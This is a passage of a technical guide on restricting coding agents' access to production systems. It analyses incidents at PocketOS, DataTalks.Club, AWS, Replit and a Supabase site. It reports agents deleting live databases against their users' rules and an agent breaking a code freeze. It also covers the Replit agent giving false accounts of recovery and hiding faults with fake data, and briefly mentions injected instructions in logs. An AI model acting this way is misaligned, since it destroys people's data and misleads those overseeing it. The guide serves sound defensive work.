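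Railway recovered the missing data a day or two later. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with a date of Monday, 27 April. The discrepancy may only reflect a different time zone.

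### Where the accounts differ

Neither Crane nor Railway is a neutral witness. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says he has contacted lawyers, and Railway has a product to defend. Cursor doesn't appear to have given its own account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and ABC News had asked both companies for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails "can stop" commands that would destroy production environments, but he doesn't say which of Cursor's approval and sandbox settings were on. That makes it hard to know whether a Cursor control failed or was switched off.

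The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both date the incident to 24 April. This fits Crane's post from Saturday the 25th, which says "yesterday afternoon". Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describe a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, "30+ hours" is the time since the deletion, with Railway still unable to say whether it could recover the data. His customers were by then working again from the old backup, with large gaps, so some service returned in less than 30 hours, but the missing data took longer to restore.

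Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. The 30 minutes are counted from that contact, not from the deletion. In his post, Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply, but he later complains in the same post that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave the model access to production, while Crane says the agent found the token on its own. Both can be true, since Crane apparently never meant to give the agent production access but had left a token where the agent could read it, and that token worked on production.

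Crane says Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says users could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. Crane's token had the widest scope, covering his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the right choice obvious.

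Crane could apparently have created a narrower token, as Railway says, but he is probably right that he couldn't have limited it to managing domains. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works but not on which operations it can perform, except for the permissions that outside apps request when a user logs in. If Crane needed the token for production domains, a production-only version might still have been able to delete the production volume.

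Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't directly address the sentence Crane quotes. Either way, Crane couldn't restore the recent backups himself and had to wait for Railway.

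The OECD entry reports significant data loss, which was a fair description on the day Crane posted. Crane, Cooper and Abdelwahab all later said Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware more cautiously describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

### What the agent's "confession" can show

Much of the publicity came from the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It said that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the rules it had broken. The press called this a confession, but a model answers such a question by generating plausible text from the messages in its context. Those may include the command and the rules, but they don't contain a reliable record of what caused the command.

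Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Two important details seem to depend on it: that the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging, and that the two environments might have shared a volume. Both are plausible, but the request that reached Railway doesn't establish either. An account-wide token might simply have let the agent look up the production volume and confuse it with another.

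Other parts of the story have better support. Crane and Railway both published the command, and Crane showed ServiceNow his session log, the file that held the token, and his project rules. According to ServiceNow, the rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. But the rule the agent quoted names destructive *git* commands, and a web request to delete a volume isn't one. A sensible person would apply the rule anyway, but its wording allows a narrower reading.

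### What would have broken each link

| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The staging credential didn't work | Checking the task's credentials before the agent starts | A different error could lead to the same improvisation |
| The agent could read the token | Storing the token in a password manager, or hiding unrelated files from the agent | The task may need the file that contains a token |
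| The token covered the whole account | A token limited to one project and environment | It might still delete volumes there |
| The command could reach Railway | A network allowlist without Railway's API | A task that deploys to staging may need that API |
| The API deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the owner can cancel, or confirmation through a channel the agent can't use | Somebody has to notice the deletion, or read the request before approving it |
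| The backups became unavailable too | A copy under a different account, with a different credential | An old or untested copy may be little use |
| Recovery took days | A rehearsed restore and an agreed recovery time with the provider | This shortens the damage but doesn't prevent it |

The easiest control for Crane would have been to keep the token out of that file. He says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do, which is a good reason not to depend on developers remembering what each token can do. A classifier that blocks searches for credentials might also have stopped the agent.

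Cursor's sandbox could also have blocked the request, even though the agent could read the token, if the user's settings didn't allow connections to Railway and the command couldn't run outside the sandbox.

Delaying deletions protects customers even when they forget to narrow a token or make other mistakes, because the provider can apply the delay to everyone at once. Railway already delayed deletions from the dashboard by 48 hours, and Abdelwahab describes the code for this in another post. The older API route that the agent called had no delay. Railway added one within days, and delayed the deletion of backups too.

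Users can mistake a delayed deletion for a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained to Railway that its delete commands had no effect, and kept repeating them because the volumes were still listed. Railway replied that one of the volumes was already in the 48-hour window. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete, so the API's response should clearly indicate that the deletion is pending.

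Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives an agent a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's agent tools and called the API directly. Connecting it to the MCP server would not have removed the powerful token from the file where the agent found it.

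### Finding credentials before the agent starts

A developer can do this search in the account, terminal and sandbox where the agent will run, since credentials that can't be reached from there matter less. It's better not to have the agent do the search, because any secret it found would enter its message list and go to the model's provider.

1. **Environment variables.** List their names without printing the values. In the bash shell, `compgen -e` does this. Look for names that contain words such as `TOKEN`, `KEY` or `PASSWORD`, and for database addresses, which often include a password.
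2. **Files.** Run a secret scanner over every folder the agent can read, including neighbouring projects, old scripts and files that git ignores. Crane's token was in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. **Repository history.** A token that someone deleted last year may still be in an earlier commit, and it may still work.
4. **Saved logins.** Check the command-line programs for GitHub, npm, the cloud provider and the database, as well as SSH keys. The agent can use these without ever seeing a secret. The malicious Nx packages uploaded stolen data through developers' own GitHub logins.
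5. **Connected tools.** List the MCP servers and browser sessions available to the agent, and find out which account each one uses.
6. **CI jobs.** For each job that the agent's branch can start, note which secrets it receives and whether its repository token can write. Then check which other jobs the agent can start, and whether old branches contain unsafe versions of them.
7. **Actual scope.** Look up each credential in the provider's settings. Ignore its name and original purpose, and write down the most damaging single request it could make, such as deleting a database, publishing a package or issuing another credential.
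8. **Removal.** Revoke what nobody uses and replace broad tokens with narrower ones. Deleting the file isn't enough if a copy may exist elsewhere.
9. **A harmless test.** From the agent's environment, try an operation that should fail and would do no damage if it succeeded, such as listing the production databases. If the list appears, the agent can still reach production.

The first search might take an afternoon, but later ones should be much quicker. The search is worth repeating whenever someone connects a new tool or logs in to another service on the same account. If a developer signs in to the production console to check one customer's order, the agent may still be able to use that login hours later.

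## Deployments, cloud infrastructure and incident response

After a billing engineer merges the fix for the tax bug, a program still has to put it on the shop's servers. An agent may be able to start that program or change the servers directly. Branch rules don't protect production from an agent that can change it by another route.

### From merged code to a live service

CI installs the merged code in staging first. If the tests there pass, a person or the pipeline releases the same build to production. People call this a deployment, but they also use the word for changes with very different consequences.

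| Change | Example at the shop | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview deployment | A temporary copy of the site, built from the agent's branch, at its own web address | Anyone who has the address | Delete the copy |
| Production release | The tax fix goes live | Customers | Send them back to the previous version |
| Configuration change | A new tax rate, with the same code | Customers, often all at once | Restore the old value, if anyone recorded it |
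| Infrastructure change | A larger database server, a new firewall rule | Everything that relies on the resource | Reverse the change, which may be impossible after a deletion |

A preview is the safest of these for an agent to deploy, provided that it is separate from production. If its settings contain the production database's address, a test order on the preview is recorded as a real order in the shop's accounts. Configuration changes probably get less scrutiny than they deserve. A team may review every line of code yet let anyone change settings in a web console, so an agent that can't merge code could still change what customers pay.

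### What Vercel's deployment figure counts

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier. In another post, Vercel originally reported a share of over 30%, following a 1,000% increase in six months. A 1,000% increase to 30% implies a starting share just under 3%, which is consistent with the June announcement. Vercel has since updated the post to say that the share was above 50% in September.

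These deployments include previews. According to an instruction file for Vercel in SkillsMP, a catalogue of such files for agents, a project connected to git gets a preview for every push to a branch other than the production one. If an agent pushes nine commits one at a time while working on the tax fix, and an engineer then merges the branch, Vercel creates nine previews and one production deployment. The agent has triggered 90% of the deployments without releasing anything to customers. Vercel's figure is good evidence that agents build and test a lot of software on its platform, but it doesn't measure how often they release it.

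Agents can deploy to production if a customer lets them. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* describes agents that write code, open a pull request, check the preview and ship to production with no human involvement. Vercel's command-line tool can also deploy a folder straight to production, so a team that relies on branch rules to keep an agent out of production also has to check what the agent's Vercel token allows.

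### Gradual release and automatic rollback

A team can reduce the damage from a bad release by giving the new version to a few customers first. It might send 1% of orders to the new version, watch for problems, and raise the share in steps. If errors pass a set limit, the release program automatically returns everyone to the old version.

An automatic rollback responds only to the metrics it is set to monitor. If a bug makes an online shop charge tax twice, its pages still load normally, so a rollback triggered by server errors wouldn't catch the bug. The shop would have to monitor something like the average tax per order.

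A small share of traffic also takes longer to reveal a fault. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and a bad release overcharges one customer in 20. The monitor needs five bad orders to detect the fault, and the rollback takes half an hour after that. The number of overcharged customers is roughly:

$$N = k + s\lambda t$$

Here $k$ is the five orders needed for detection, $s$ is the share of orders going to the new version, $\lambda$ is the rate of bad orders at full traffic (about 21 an hour), and $t$ is the half-hour delay. A full release overcharges about 15 people, and the monitor detects the fault in 14 minutes. A 1% release overcharges five, but detection takes a day. Starting at 10% seems a better choice for a shop of this size, because it overcharges six people and detection takes about two and a half hours.

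If an agent starts the release, somebody else should control the rollout percentage and the error limit. An agent that can edit both could turn a gradual release into a full one, perhaps because it mistook the slow schedule for a fault.

A rollback, like the original code fix, doesn't correct existing orders, and the old code may not work with a database that the new version has changed.

Agents can also check a release before it goes out. In June, AWS (2026) announced a preview of this feature for its DevOps Agent, which reviews code changes for production safety and runs tests. Its possible recommendations include "BLOCK" and "Deploy with Caution", according to AWS's *What's new*. A "BLOCK" recommendation does not stop a release unless the pipeline enforces it.

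### Why an agent may plan but not apply

Vercel manages the servers for its customers. Companies that manage their own cloud infrastructure often describe it in text files and use a program such as Terraform to make the infrastructure match the files. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The `terraform plan` command compares the text files, the state file and the cloud account, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes all the resources recorded in the state file.

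Suppose the shop wants to change a setting on its database server. The agent edits one line and runs `terraform plan`. Some settings can change while the database runs, but others require Terraform to delete the database and create an empty one with the same name. The plan shows whether Terraform will delete the database, which isn't apparent from the edited line.

Planning an infrastructure change mostly needs read access, while applying it needs permission to create, change and delete resources. A team can give the agent a read-only credential and keep the write credential in a CI job that runs only after someone approves the plan. The agent can still do most of the work, including finding the right setting, correcting errors and planning again.

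The approval should cover one saved plan, and the job should apply that exact file. If the job makes a new plan after the approval, it may apply changes that nobody has read. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was created.

Running a Terraform plan also carries some risk. State files often contain passwords in plain text, and a configuration can make Terraform run other programs during the plan, so the agent should run plans in a sandbox even if its credential is read-only.

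Teams can add protections that don't depend on anyone reading the plan carefully. A CI rule can reject every plan that deletes a database. Deletion protection, a setting on the database, makes the cloud provider refuse to delete it until someone turns the setting off. This prevents accidents by people as well as agents, but an agent whose credential can change the setting may turn it off to get past the refusal.

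Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before a change runs. This helps when the person directing the agent has misunderstood the situation, because that person would approve the wrong command.

### How Claude Code deleted a live course platform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and machine learning. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote about the incident under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and later gave Rootly an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

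Grigorev was moving another website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it in a separate Terraform project, but he added it to the course platform's project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was using a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and planned to create everything again.

In the interview, Grigorev says the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

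Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, and he let it continue.

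| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work on the new laptop | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted apply | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live platform | The live platform |

Because the agent had replaced the state file, the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform. It would otherwise have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates.

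Terraform deleted the live database because the agent restored the old state file and then ran a command that deletes every resource listed in it. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but a missing state file could not have made Terraform delete the database.

Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. These instructions did not help once he agreed to a command he thought would delete only duplicates. A new Terraform plan would probably have revealed the mistake, because it would have listed the live database for deletion. Terraform normally displays that list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation.

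The nightly database snapshots disappeared along with the database. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and support replied in about 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt other parts of the platform fairly quickly with Terraform, because its configuration files described the servers and network. Those files didn't include the students' homework.

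Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He moved the state file to cloud storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He gave the new website its own Terraform project but kept it in the same AWS account. He thought it would be excessive for one person to use separate accounts or a tool such as Atlantis that applies production changes only through CI.

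That choice is defensible for a small project, although an agent with a broad AWS credential could still reach both websites. The easiest useful change was probably to give the agent a credential that couldn't delete the course platform. The agent could still have planned the new site, but its request to delete the live database would have failed.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Grigorev had no colleague to approve the command. Amazon had many engineers who could have approved a production change in December 2025, but the Financial Times reports that those involved didn't need anyone else's approval.

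The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper account published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI.

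| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | A brief interruption to Cost Explorer, in one region |
| The change | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | Its public reply doesn't describe the change |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, with no second approval | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
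| Cause | Engineers let an AI agent act without intervention | User error, with AI involved by coincidence |
| Another incident | Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool, contributed to a second outage | No second event affected AWS |

In both accounts, a service failed in December, an AI tool was involved, and the permissions in use were too broad. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS, so its failure did not stop their websites or databases. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It described the affected region as one of 39 worldwide in its public reply, and as one of two in mainland China in its statement to The Decoder. The second description gives a better idea of what customers there lost.

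Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give a duration, so its length remains unsettled. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) also treats the deletion as reported rather than established and the mid-December date as approximate. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, to tear down and replace the environment. That would explain how one decision removed so much, but Quinn, a critic of Amazon's response, doesn't give a source for it.

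Amazon disputes where the second incident happened, a narrower objection than its phrase "entirely false" suggests. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS. However, the newspaper also quotes a senior AWS employee who counted at least two production outages.

The main dispute is over the cause, but both explanations can be true. The role allowed the deletion, and the agent may have chosen it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role, but the agent's involvement still matters because an engineer might have chosen a less drastic fix. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures to check this against.

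Amazon also says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineers may have turned the prompts off, or someone may have approved the deletion without understanding it. Even when the prompts are on, approval by the engineer who started the work is not approval by a second person.

After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. An engineer whose role is too broad now needs a colleague's approval to use it in production, whether the engineer types the commands or delegates them. How much this helps depends on what the request specifies. A colleague might reasonably approve "access to fix Cost Explorer", and the agent could still delete the environment during the session. If the request named the deletion, the reviewer could object. Peer review also doesn't narrow the role, so the team still has to do that.

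Another dispute followed in March, over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reproduces the Financial Times's report of an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents.

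Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, then, the tool contributed to an outage without needing production permissions, because an engineer who had them acted on its advice.

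### Agents that investigate live incidents

Cloud companies now sell agents that read logs, metrics and recent releases when an alarm goes off, then propose a cause and a remedy. AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also make changes, but the limits on those changes differ considerably between the two.

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default access | Reading, plus opening tickets and support cases | Reading, plus managing alerts, with write access if the customer chooses the Privileged level |
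| Changes to resources | Off until the customer enables them | Any Azure operation that its permissions allow |
| Approval | An operator approves each change | Required in Review mode, not in Autonomous mode |
| Permissions for an approved change | Temporary and limited to the approved operation | The agent's own role, or an administrator's permissions on loan |

On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes to resources. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested this feature and quoted AWS's guide at length. AWS's ready-made policy for the agent permits nearly every operation outside identity and account management, but the agent never receives all of that access at once. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials limited to that operation and the resources involved. The operation must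 also be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent refuses to delete resources even if its role allows it and the operator approves.

Takayama removed a firewall rule from a demonstration system, which cut the system off from its database. The agent planned a repair but couldn't carry it out, because the operation that restores the rule wasn't on AWS's list of permitted operations. In another test, with a broken network route, the agent asked for approval, added the missing route and restored the service. Narrow permissions therefore blocked the repair in one of only two tests, and a person would have had to restore the firewall rule by hand.

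A June 2026 copy of AWS's security guide warns that attackers may hide instructions in the logs or resource labels the agent reads. One defence it lists is that the agent can't change resources. A customer who enables changes gives up part of that defence and relies more on the operator and the narrow credentials. AWS also says that the agent doesn't remove personal information from its summaries, so giving it read access to logs can spread customers' details.

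Microsoft controls what its agent can access separately from whether it needs approval to act. For production incidents, it recommends Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action, such as a restart, and an administrator approves or denies it. However, new incident response plans default to Autonomous mode. A team that chose the Privileged level and kept this default would have an agent that could change production without approval.

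The Reader level is safer but not strictly read-only. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, an agent at this level can close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the account that groups a customer's Azure resources. An agent that misdiagnosed a fault could close the alert while the fault was still affecting customers.

If a Reader-level agent needs to restart a service, it asks an administrator to lend it permissions. The administrator may be thinking only about the restart when clicking "Grant permissions", but in what Microsoft calls deep investigations, the agent can reuse those permissions for every operation in the same task. AWS's approach, in which each approval covers one named operation, seems clearly better.

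### Faster recovery or a wrong repair

Suppose the shop's checkout slows down at 3 a.m. while the on-call engineer is asleep. An agent that could act immediately might fix the problem before most customers noticed, but if the agent misdiagnoses the cause, the damage depends on its permissions.

| Permission | How it could help | What a wrong diagnosis could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Finds the cause sooner | Lead a person to make the wrong repair |
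| Restart a service | Clears a program that has run out of memory | Interrupt customers briefly and erase evidence of the real cause |
| Roll back a release | Removes a fault that the release introduced | Bring back an old fault, or run old code on a changed database |
| Reconfigure | Adds capacity or repairs a network rule | Cut off a working service, expose a private one or raise the bill |

Acting without approval shortens the expected outage when:

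$$w > c(1-p)D$$

Here $w$ is the time spent waiting for a person, $p$ is the chance that the agent's diagnosis is right, $c$ is the share of wrong repairs the person would have stopped, and $D$ is the extra outage a wrong repair causes. Suppose the wait is ten minutes, the agent is right 90% of the time, and the person catches every mistake. The agent should act alone only if a wrong repair would add less than 100 minutes to the outage.

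In Microsoft's example, a restart causes 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, so the agent could reasonably do it on its own. If a wrong repair caused a 13-hour interruption, like the one reported at Amazon, the agent would have to be right about 98.7% of the time to justify skipping the ten-minute wait. The formula counts only time, so it doesn't justify letting an agent risk deleting data that nobody can restore.

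Permission to roll back is often a good one to add after permission to restart, provided that the agent can return only to a version that recently worked and the database hasn't changed since. General permission to reconfigure is much harder to justify because it includes both trivial changes and ones that could take the shop offline. The team could instead prepare a few specific changes, such as adding two servers up to a fixed maximum, and let the agent choose among them.

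The AWS and Microsoft guides explain how to limit their agents but don't give the success rates this calculation needs. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then allowing autonomy for the kinds of incident where people consistently approve them. That may be too short for a small company. If the company has one incident a week, it will see at most four, and an agent that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 66% chance of making no mistakes on four incidents. The company could learn more by giving the agent read access to saved logs from past incidents and comparing its diagnoses with the causes engineers found.

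## Databases, backups and the separation of production from testing

If an agent breaks an online shop's checkout code, the team can restore yesterday's version from git. Customers' orders are stored in a database instead, which changes all day and often has no second copy. If an agent deletes the orders, the shop can recover only those that someone had already copied elsewhere.

Restoring data also causes more problems than restoring code, since day-old code usually still works. A day-old copy of the order table is missing everything customers have bought since. An agent's access to live data therefore needs tighter limits than its access to a branch.

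### What a database account allows

A program logs in to a database with a connection string, a line of text that holds the database's address and usually an account name and password. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can grant an account separate rights to read, add, change or delete rows, and can restrict some of these to particular columns. Normally only an account that owns a table can change its structure or delete it.

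Many small projects use one database account for everything, including changes to the tables. If a developer gives an agent that account's connection string to look up a single order, the agent can also delete the order table.

| Task at the shop | Rights the task needs |
|---|---|
| Find the orders taxed twice | Reading a few columns of the order table |
| Overwrite the wrong amounts | The same, plus changing the tax and total columns |
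| Record refunds and leave the orders alone | The same reading rights, plus adding rows to a refund table |
| Develop a change to the tables | Ownership of a throwaway database |
| Apply that change to production | Ownership of the live tables, held by a CI job |

Limiting which columns an agent can change doesn't limit how many rows it can change. An agent that may change the tax column can set the tax on every order to zero by leaving one condition out of a query. Adding refund rows is safer because a mistake leaves the original orders intact, although the shop could still lose money if another program pays the refunds automatically.

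### Copies that survive a deletion

People often use "backup" for several protections that cover different accidents.

| Protection | How it works | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only replica | A continuously updated second copy that answers queries but accepts no changes from its users | A deletion in the original, which soon reaches the replica too |
| Point-in-time recovery | The provider keeps a full copy and a log of later changes, then replays the log up to a chosen moment | Loss of the copy and the log themselves |
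| Delayed deletion | The provider keeps a deleted database for some days before erasing it | Deleted rows or tables inside a database that still exists |
| Backup under another account | The production account's credentials can't alter or delete the copy | Changes made since the last copy |

Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that its seven-day deletion delay applies when someone removes a whole database, and that recovering lost rows or tables is a different process. A deletion command run inside the database takes effect without that delay, so a team probably needs at least two safeguards.

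### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent about nine days building an app with Replit, a service that hosts apps and has an agent that writes them from plain-language instructions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies, and the app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the team never imagined this setup.

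Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. The project's instruction file, `replit.md`, also told it to show every proposed change and wait for permission. Both were only written instructions, and the agent still had write access to the database. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted everything during the freeze. SaaStr puts the losses at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

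In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent says it ran `npm run db:push` without permission because the database appeared empty. `npm run` starts a script that the project defines, in this case `db:push`. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that push commands change a database to match the structure described in the code and can delete data that no longer fits.

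If the database was already empty, the push command can't have deleted the records. The agent may have looked in the wrong place, or an earlier command may have deleted them. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised an investigation in a post that NDTV reproduces. Without a database log, it seems safer to say that the agent reported running the push command than that the command caused the loss.

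The number of warnings about the freeze is also less clear than later retellings suggest. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters and connects them with the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) takes the remark about eleven warnings from a video in which he also complained that the agent had filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people, so he may have been referring to either problem.

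### What the agent got wrong, and what came back

Several of the agent's statements were false.

| The agent's statement | What Lemkin or others reported |
|---|---|
| Almost all systems were working | Lemkin said it had covered up faults with fake data and reports |
| A rollback couldn't restore the database, because every version was gone | The rollback worked |
| There were no automatic backups | A backup existed |
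| It had destroyed "months of work" | The project was about nine days old |

The agent's statements about recovery could have done the most harm, because Lemkin might have given up on restoring the data. Replit's published instructions already said that a rollback covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent couldn't consult Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may simply have given a plausible answer about a product it knew little about. Anyone who loses data should check the provider's recovery page or call its support team before accepting an agent's claim that the data can't be recovered.

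The data was back by 19 July, but accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune says Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both could be true if he used Replit's rollback himself. Development and production shared a database, which let the agent developing the app delete live records. This probably also explains why rolling back the development environment could restore them.

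None of these accounts identifies a record that was permanently lost. A rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, so Lemkin may have lost some recent changes. heise online says he lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr uses a similar figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion, and most of that work presumably survived. Masad offered a refund. The Stack considered "production" too grand a term for a quickly built pet project, and heise online also calls it a demo app, though one with real data.

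### What Replit changed

By 20 July, Masad said Replit had begun to give each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that this was still in beta. Replit also planned a mode for discussing changes without making them, and gave the agent access to its recovery documentation.

The separation took much longer to reach all users. Replit moved new development databases to its own infrastructure in December 2025. Copies of older apps could still share a database with the original until Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026. Its documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an older app uses one database for both development and production.

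For databases that Replit manages, the agent can now change the development copy but can only read production, through a replica. This would have prevented a direct deletion like Lemkin's. The agent can still prepare a harmful change, because Replit applies the development database's new structure to production when the user publishes an app and approves the changes. Replit flags changes that could remove data, and the user can first test the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes applied. But Replit warns that if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the column's data is lost.

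Users can also connect an outside database by saving its connection string in the project. Replit's promise about production covers only the databases it manages, so an agent that can read that string might still be able to change live data.

In the forum post *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user says that the agent connected an app to the wrong production database and that it took eight hours to find the right one. The user also says the agent repeatedly reported that development and production shared a database. The complaint is unverified, but it describes a different fault from Lemkin's, because an app can appear to have lost its data when it is only connected to the wrong database.

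The code freeze remains harder to enforce. Lemkin said the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted about the problem, and SaaStr doubts that a planning mode would enforce one. A team that controls its own systems can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write credentials until the freeze ends.

### The Claude Opus 5 case

About a year later, another agent, Claude Code, erased a live database after treating it as a disposable one. In a Reddit post quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer said this happened "within 10 mins" of trying the agent, and that older models had never done it to the same project.

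The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed retelling. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. He connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database at Supabase, a database hosting service, and let it run commands and fix problems with the structure and content. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure (schema migrations).

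Prisma keeps a project's migrations in a folder. Older versions of Prisma compare that folder with the current design by replaying every migration in a second database, called the shadow database. Prisma empties it first, without asking for confirmation, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from the project's migration folder, which was out of date. The folder had no entries for two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, so those disappeared. The site's other 20 tables lost their contents.

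The agent therefore specified the address explicitly, but the published accounts don't establish why it chose that one. According to Madden, Supabase users often have to supply a shadow database by hand. If the live address was the only one in the project, the agent may have used it because the command required one. It may also have misunderstood the option. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the shadow and main databases, but the warning doesn't prevent anyone from doing so.

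A rule that blocks commands by name might well have allowed `migrate diff`, because the name suggests a comparison and the command does output one. The deletion was a side effect of preparing the shadow database. With an account that could only read the live database, Prisma couldn't have removed the tables.

| | Replit, July 2025 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why a development command could reach live data | Replit used one database for both | The agent gave the live address as the shadow database |
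| Command | `npm run db:push`, according to the agent | `prisma migrate diff` |
| The user's instructions | Change nothing without permission | Fix the structure and content |
| Extent | About 2,400 records | 22 tables, including almost 130 records of tools, plus users and reviews |
| Recovery | A rollback restored the data | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups |

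Neither the incident database nor Antipov's account records how much of the recovered data came from backups, or whether every user and review came back. This matters because Antipov could rewrite a tool's description, but a visitor's review is hard to reconstruct without a copy.

### Making the tool refuse

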